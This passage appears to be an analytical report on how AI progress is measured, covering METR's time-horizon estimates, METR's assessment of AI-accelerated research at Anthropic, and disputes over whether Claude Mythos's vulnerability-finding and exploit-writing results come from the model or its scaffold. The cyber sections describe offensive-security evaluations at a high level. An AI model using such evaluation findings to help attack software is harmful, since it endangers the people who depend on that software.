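The change of method shortened the doubling time calculated from the same two models. OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 877 days later. Under the old method, their horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, a 25.6-fold increase, which is 4.68 doublings, or one every 188 days. Under the new method, they were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase, which is 5.93 doublings, or one every 148 days.

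When METR changed its measuring method, the doubling time implied by GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell by 40 days, or 21%, though neither model had changed. About half of the extra growth came from a lower estimate for GPT-4 and half from a higher one for GPT-5. The doubling time for the whole trend since 2023 also fell by 21%, so METR's decision to re-measure fewer models is not needed to explain that fall.

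METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones. Two tasks that each take a person four hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If the added long tasks suit AI agents, strong models will score higher, while weak models that fail nearly all long tasks will gain little.

GPT-4's estimate was also unstable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A small difference in results can therefore shift a horizon in that range a long way, and both of GPT-4's estimates fall there. Fithian concludes that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30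 minutes to 5 hours. This difference could account for some of the fast growth since 2024. METR's estimates are between 5 and 9 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, so models passed through most of the easier range between the two releases.

### Whether AI progress had sped up

Some readers took the update as news that AI progress had accelerated. They had some grounds, since the old method alone gave a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019 and 109 days when measured from 2024. Five months before the update, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

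The drop from 165 to 131 days is different, because both figures describe the same period. If the new tasks are better, as METR believes, readers could correctly conclude that progress since 2023 had been faster than they had thought, but not that it had sped up since the last chart.

The original chart showed horizons doubling every seven months, while the new method gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Most of that difference comes from looking at a shorter, more recent period, and the rest comes from the new method. The easiest mistake is to combine the two columns of the table by comparing these figures directly, which makes the pace appear to more than double.

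In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) gave the doubling time as roughly seven months. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave it as four months and wrongly attributed that figure to the original plot, which had shown seven. A reader of both articles could easily have thought that progress had sped up between February and November. But METR had published both figures in January, seven months for the trend since 2019 and four months for the trend since 2023.

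### Old software against new

METR had changed the tasks and the software together, so the new estimates alone could not show which change mattered more. It therefore ran three models in all four combinations. Their horizons, in minutes, were:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
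| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Neither the new tasks nor the new software alone had much effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. Either change alone cut GPT-4o's horizon by about a third, and both together cut it only slightly more. The new software lowered o3's horizon on the old tasks but made almost no difference on the new ones. METR also compared five models' success rates on each of the old tasks and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, the old software. It concluded that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts, and that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall change.

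The trend depends on the ratio between models' horizons. In the original setup, o3's horizon was 10 times GPT-4o's. That ratio rose to 13 when METR changed only the software, 19 when it changed only the tasks, and about 24 when it changed both. These ratios are rough because METR rounded some horizons to the nearest minute and repeated runs differ by chance. They still support METR's conclusion that the tasks mattered more, though the software may also have mattered for this pair.

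METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model, and never ran it in Inspect, the new software. The software change therefore cannot explain why the model's time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, so the drop must come from the tasks or from chance. The new trend line also still mixes results from the two kinds of evaluation software.

### A correction to the curve

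On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted a curve to each model's results. The fitting program had applied a penalty for steep slopes (a form of regularization), which made every curve a little too shallow.

A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the long end of the suite or beyond it, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Alexander Barry of METR reported that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

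The mistake had therefore made progress look slightly too fast. If the correction had cut GPT-5's 214-minute estimate by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between them would have risen only from 148 days to 156. The mistake also can't explain the January change, because both the old and the new estimates contained it.

Barry also found that a model can get a longer 50% horizon by failing a few easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry changed its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply.

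Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the most accurate on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that the individual slopes partly reflect noise.

### Twelve hours, or seven, or five

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have included them in training data. For most models, excluding these tasks from the estimate changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, sometimes upward. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

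METR doubts that contamination caused this gap. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the ones responsible for the gap. Almost all of these came from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. METR's suite includes five of them, all public. Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time on four of the five, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time on the same four. Most of these problems involve making something faster or more accurate, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work on other tasks too.

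The split can't isolate any effect of contamination, because removing the public tasks also removes every RE-Bench problem, and with them a kind of work. To separate the two, METR would need new, private problems of the same kind. The comparison does show how much a handful of tasks can matter for a model near the top of the scale.

The human times are another source of uncertainty. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest are probably on that list because their times are too high, which lengthens the horizons of models that can do them. To correct for this, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extended the trend backward to no noise at all. These are the results for Opus 4.6, all from the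 same runs:

| | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The noise correction is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A developer or a critic could choose either end of that range and defend the choice.

### Why the growth survives

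METR can reply that it never claimed to know these horizons precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. All four figures in the table fall within that interval, though the last barely does.

Time horizons grew under either estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about 1,060 days after the first GPT-4. The doubling time between the two models is 138 days if Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and about 163 days if its horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes. The lower estimate is less than half the higher one, but it adds less than a month to the doubling time because it removes only a little more than one of the six or seven doublings in that period.

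An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, such as human times that are all twice too long, doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

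This is a good answer to doubts that horizons have grown fast, but a weaker answer to whether growth has sped up by a fifth, because changing the tasks moved the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions. METR notes that 131 days lies within the old method's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But it also notes that those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. Chance alone should therefore move the estimate less than the intervals suggest.

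The newest models have also reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on May 8, 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Above 16 hours, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, because the model fails few of the tasks. Two successive models could both pass nearly every task and still get very different horizons because of a few failures.

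METR responded by changing the method again. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Tasks like these cover work that the earlier suites left out, but they also make horizons from the new suite harder to compare with earlier ones.

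### Anthropic's doubled pace

Two weeks before that update, METR published a different kind of measurement. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

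The published estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and not from time horizons. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

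The main comparison used the same company and the same index for both periods. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. However, the benchmark scores came from Anthropic. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not run a matched re-test itself.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could state where they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that METR had further reasons for its estimate, but they can't check them.

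Changes in setup could explain part of the acceleration. A single improvement, such as a better scaffold introduced in late 2025, would raise all later scores by a similar amount, producing a jump after which the old pace would resume. Setups could explain a lasting increase in pace only if they kept improving faster than before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's trend since October 2025 as rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before then. Better setups would have to add some 14 points a year beyond what they already added, almost as much as all of Anthropic's earlier yearly progress. That seems unlikely because well-made scaffolds usually differ by only a few percentage points on current models, although larger computing budgets during tests might add more.

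A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay found that the data fit well with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. The evidence against a jump alone comes mainly from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos, and that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

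The baseline may be a bigger problem than the newest scores. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the measured acceleration would come from an understated baseline, as in the reinforcement-learning papers that had tested their starting models badly. Brinsa adds that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

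An error in Anthropic's own testing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the ordinary Epoch index shows a similar change. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this after METR's report and suggested another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, so their acceleration in late 2025 could be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, a year later. In that case the models really did improve faster, but AI assistance with research would explain less of the acceleration.

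METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled and the contributions add up, Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this attribution. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor.

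The cause matters because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. According to Cotra, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. Cotra believes Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, but agrees that their risk of causing catastrophe was low. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

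## Whether a dangerous capability belongs to the model or the system: cyber claims, 2023 to 2026

Safety decisions about hacking also depend on what caused a capability gain. A developer that finds its new model can break into computers may limit who can use the model, but this helps only if the ability comes mainly from the model. If most of the ability comes from a scaffold, people with a weaker model and a good scaffold will have much of it too.

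*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured the contribution of prompts, tools and scaffolds in units of training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of such an addition is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40 alone and 50 with a web browser. If a model without a browser needs 5C to score 50, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

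One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on these questions the tools helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use them took about 0.1% of the compute used for its original training.

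Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds derived from other papers. The unit can also mislead, because a calculator helps only with calculation, while extra training tends to help with many tasks. But most of the additions they studied were worth a factor of more than 5, and the training they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many people besides the developer could therefore make a model more dangerous after its release. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protections start before a model's measured ability reaches the level considered hazardous.

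### Anthropic's claim for Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that it had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It was also much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for this and credited general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

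The scaffold was simple, and Anthropic had used it before. The model ran in Claude Code, inside a container with no internet access, and first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate agents then each started from a different file, with a prompt that essentially asked them to find a vulnerability. They could run the software to test their ideas, and another agent checked their reports. Anthropic made about a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, and found a subtle 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings.

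Searching for unknown flaws rules out contamination, since a model can't have memorized a flaw nobody has reported. But such a search doesn't show how many of those flaws an older model would have found in a thousand runs.

### Small models and isolated code

AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, argued that "the moat is the system, not the model." Fort had given eight small or inexpensive models the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time, found the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. On the harder OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another recovered part of it.

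These conditions were much easier than Anthropic's. Mythos started with a whole project, while AISLE's models saw only the flawed function and some context. The OpenBSD prompt also told them which comparison in the code to consider, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a writer with a background in penetration testing (authorized hacking to find weaknesses). But AISLE's models had no tools and answered in a single call, so they couldn't test their ideas as Mythos could. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on how the models would do in a fully autonomous search. AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but did not have them build or run anything.

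A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD code had been repaired. AISLE tested six models three times each on both versions:

| | Flawed code, correct verdicts | Repaired code, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
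| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three of the six models called the code vulnerable every time, even when it was not. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored eight out of eight on the original test, which had the same weakness as the prime-number test that contained only primes. The models did better than such a program because they also explained the FreeBSD flaw correctly. But a scanner has to judge thousands of functions, nearly all of them harmless. If one function in 10,000 has a serious flaw and a model raises false alarms on 5% of the others, it will produce about 500 false alarms for one real discovery.

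Fort took the false alarms as further evidence that the surrounding system matters, because something has to filter them out. The argument is reasonable, but a test that supplies the right function can't show that AISLE's system would have chosen it. The review describes a follow-up in which AISLE rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, and notes that AISLE made no such claim about the OpenBSD flaw.

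### A test closer to Anthropic's

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make the task harder. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Semgrep ran each model eight times per file, then repeated the test with only the flawed function:

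| | Whole file | Flawed function only |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD: correct main finding and part of the mechanism | 2 of 40 runs | about 25 of 40 runs |
| OpenBSD: all three parts of the flaw | 0 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

(In one of the four complete OpenBSD answers, the model went on to call the code safe.)

Semgrep's headline was that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", which is nearly right for whole files. The single-function results are closer to AISLE's than the headline suggests. Semgrep gave full marks on the FreeBSD flaw only to answers that included particular details about its size, and no run did, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all 16 of their runs. The prompts and models were the same in both halves of the test, so the increase from 2 runs with whole files to about 25 with single functions comes from narrowing the search.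 Both companies sell software for this.

Even the whole-file test did not reproduce the conditions of Anthropic's result. Semgrep did not run Mythos, told the models which file to examine, and made only eight attempts per model. A model that finds a flaw in 10% of its runs has a 43% chance of missing it in all eight.

A later comparison, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, did include Mythos and ranked it 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. The test covered a single type of flaw, but Mythos ran inside a product that searches for many. Semgrep also graded Mythos's answers with a language model and the others with fixed rules. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of the model's own ability.

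### Different models in the same scaffold

Tests of exploitation were better controlled. XBOW, which sells AI penetration tests and had early access to Mythos at Anthropic's invitation, ran Mythos and Opus 4.6 in its own agents. Each had up to 80 actions to exploit a known flaw on a live copy of a website. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could also read the source code. The setup still mattered a great deal. Losing access to the live site hurt performance more than losing the source code, even though every flaw was visible in the code. Mythos was also expensive. At equal cost, it was not the best model, and running GPT-5.5 for longer was often better.

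*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) varied both the model and the scaffold. It gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch for each, so it tested exploitation but not discovery. Automatic checks recorded how far each model got through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Every model had the same tools and prompt, a limit of 300 turns and three runs per flaw, and the best result for each step counted.

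Lee and Brumley then repeated the test with coaching, which meant reminders to submit partial work or keep going. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached two of the stages:

| | Plain scaffold | With coaching | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial control inside V8's sandbox, GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 20 |
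| Partial control inside V8's sandbox, Mythos | 35 | 37 | not run |
| Full code execution, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full code execution, Mythos | 18 | 16 | not run |

None of the other seven models achieved full code execution. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos in the plain scaffold added 18 flaws at that level, while moving GPT-5.5 to Codex added one. At the level of partial control, the same changes added 22 and 7, so Codex closed about a third of the gap between the two models. The scaffold's apparent importance therefore depends on which level the tester counts as a pass.

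Under the same turn limit, a Mythos run cost $204 on average and a GPT-5.5 run $51. But the weaker models usually stopped before the limit, so allowing more turns would probably not have closed the gap. Coaching did not help every model. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained partial control on 8 flaws instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical failures.

Brumley is also affiliated with Bugcrowd, a security company, and Anthropic ran the Claude models itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators then verified the results and transcripts. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also report results from ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 898 known flaws and most security defenses turned off. With Claude Code and a two-hour limit for both models, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 flaws and Mythos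 on 157.

### Which runs are missing

For the two flaws that AISLE and Semgrep studied, the runs fill three of the four cells in a table of models and scaffolds, and only roughly:

| | General-purpose scaffold | System built to find flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | Semgrep: almost always failed on whole files | AISLE: found the FreeBSD flaw |
| Mythos | Anthropic: found both | no run |

Xint's *You Don’t Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026) would strengthen the top right cell. Xint sells a code scanner and reports that it identified every flagship flaw from Anthropic's announcement in the same codebases. But both companies ran their systems after the announcement, when they knew which flaws would count as a success. The results in the three cells also come from different companies, which made different numbers of attempts, so subtracting one result from another would not give the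 effect of the model or of the scaffold.

The evidence on exploitation is much better. ExploitBench tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos in the same scaffold, and also tested GPT-5.5, but not Mythos, in its developer's own scaffold. XBOW and ExploitGym each compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos in a single scaffold. All three showed a large gain with the scaffold held fixed, so Anthropic was right to credit the model with most of the improvement in writing exploits.

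Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. It estimates that Mythos was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos's gains in finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

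The opposite evidence has a similar problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had Mythos scan its code and got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that there was "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But those tools had scanned the code first, and Stenberg had already fixed the flaws they found, including the easier ones, so any tool that went last would look weak. A fair test would give the old and new models the same unrepaired copy of the code and the same budget.

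### How the token budget changes the result

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos's performance was still improving at that limit.

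Those results depended on a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish the range. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in a separate set of shorter challenges, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

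Newer models gain more from a larger token budget. In AISI's cyber suite, the best models complete tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with 50 million. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since AISI had earlier said that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. Over the past year, the trend in this task length is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

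A matched comparison can also understate a model's progress. Giving an old and a new model 2.5 million tokens each cuts off the long tasks on which the new model has its greatest advantage. The extra gain at 50 million tokens is an interaction between the model and the budget. AISI could not say exactly how much of the ability to use long runs came from the models and how much from its scaffold, which condenses the history so that a run can continue. But models differed in this ability with the same type of scaffold, so at least part of it comes from the model.

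The name "Mythos Preview" also covered more than one set of weights. In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and had never finished Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts per version, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance. Epoch AI attributes some of the public disagreement to the existence of two versions, because people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were often looking at the earlier version's results.

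A setup error could also inflate a cyber range result. Suppose every model was mistakenly given extra access at the start of a range with no active defenders. A comparison between an old and a new model would still be fair, but a success would be weak evidence that either could do the same from an ordinary starting point or against a defended network.

Later models have continued to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on one set of hard challenges rose from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for its GPT-6 Astra.

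### Two errors with opposite consequences

Crediting the model with a scaffold's work can lead a company or government to restrict the wrong thing. If finding a flaw depends mostly on a specialist system, limiting access to Mythos will not stop someone who runs a similar system with a free model. AISLE's follow-up suggests that free models can already be used this way to find simple flaws like the one in FreeBSD. Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so restrictions on a single commercial model would mostly inconvenience defenders who wanted to use it.

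For writing exploits against well-defended software, limiting access to Mythos made more sense, because no other model in Lee and Brumley's test came close to matching it. The restriction could help only temporarily. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

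The opposite error is to dismiss a dangerous result because a scaffold helped produce it, since attackers can build scaffolds too. Anthropic's scaffold consisted mainly of a publicly available product and a short prompt, and a 50-million-token attempt at one of AISI's tasks cost about $10 on average. If AISLE is right that cheap models become effective in a good system, more people, including attackers, can find flaws than Anthropic's announcement implied.

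False alarms may also be less of a problem for attackers than for defenders. A maintainer needs someone to check each report, and checking was slow even for Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of 23,019 possible flaws by late May. An attacker can try each candidate on a private copy of the software and use the first one that works. A model that can write exploits can do this checking itself, which again makes that ability important.

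Good scaffolds take expertise, and AISLE's argument that such expertise is scarce would apply to many criminals too. None of these studies measured how long an ordinary attacker would need to build a system as good as AISLE's or XBOW's. Until a study does, a result that needed an expert scaffold is evidence of what a skilled group could do with the model, and weaker evidence of what less skilled attackers could do.

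### What safety rules ask evaluators to elicit

Safety rules usually handle this uncertainty by asking for a model's best performance in a realistic setup. Under the July 2025 version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate serious risks. This can include scaffolds, tools, additional computing during the test and further training. The effort should at least match what realistic attackers could manage, and the setup should match the one in which people are expected to use the model.

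OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, similarly aims to estimate everything an adversary could get out of a model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since revised, required a new full assessment once six months' worth of further training and better elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the underlying model was the same.

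These rules make both errors less likely, because evaluators have to test the model together with the scaffold an attacker might use. But "realistic" leaves a lot of room for judgment. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, so the choice of token budget could determine whether the model crosses a risk threshold. At AISI's prices, attackers could probably afford the larger budget.

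Scores obtained under such rules are also poor measures of progress between models. An evaluator who finds a better scaffold each year will report rising danger even if the weights never change. For safety purposes the rise is real, since attackers may find the same scaffold, but citing it as proof that the newest model is better than the last would relabel a scaffold gain as a model gain.

A company can decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold without comparing it with older models. In August 2026, after internal tests of its forthcoming model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). To rule them out, a company has to show that no realistic setup would bring the model over the threshold, regardless of which part of the system produces the capability.

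## What score reports disclose, and how to assign credit properly, 2019 to 2026

A claim of progress compares a model with an older one, so readers can judge it only if they know how the testers obtained both scores. A company can check a model against a danger threshold without mentioning older models. Organizations that write reporting rules have been slow to require details about both scores, partly because the early rules dealt with training.

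### From training checklists to evaluation guidance

In 2019 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), it asks about training details such as random seeds, hyperparameter searches and hardware. Full answers would have exposed much of the unequal tuning behind the disputes over LSTMs and image networks, but they would not show which scaffold an agent ran in or when it had to stop.

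Guidance on testing came later, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. The draft sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. In July, an international guide still referred readers to the January draft.

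Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes the draft's recommendations that evaluators design tests that allow meaningful comparisons, document the settings, estimate uncertainty and qualify their claims. The draft also recommends that they consider publishing results for each task as well as the average, and it lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement.

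*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. It separates the scoring of answers, which should be the same for every model, from the prompts and settings that produce them. Evaluators may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to know the most it can do. The guide does not cover agent tests, where the setup matters most, or the interpretation of results.

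NIST's July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has a similar gap. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters and leaves the documentation of entire AI systems to future work, because practices for it are less mature. In August NIST also released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft framework for testing whole systems, including agents. NIST describes it as a method for designing customized assessments, so it is not a common format for reporting scores.

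### The September 2026 launch tables

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced models in the same week of September 2026, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted. Each company published a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks:

| | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% |
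| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% |

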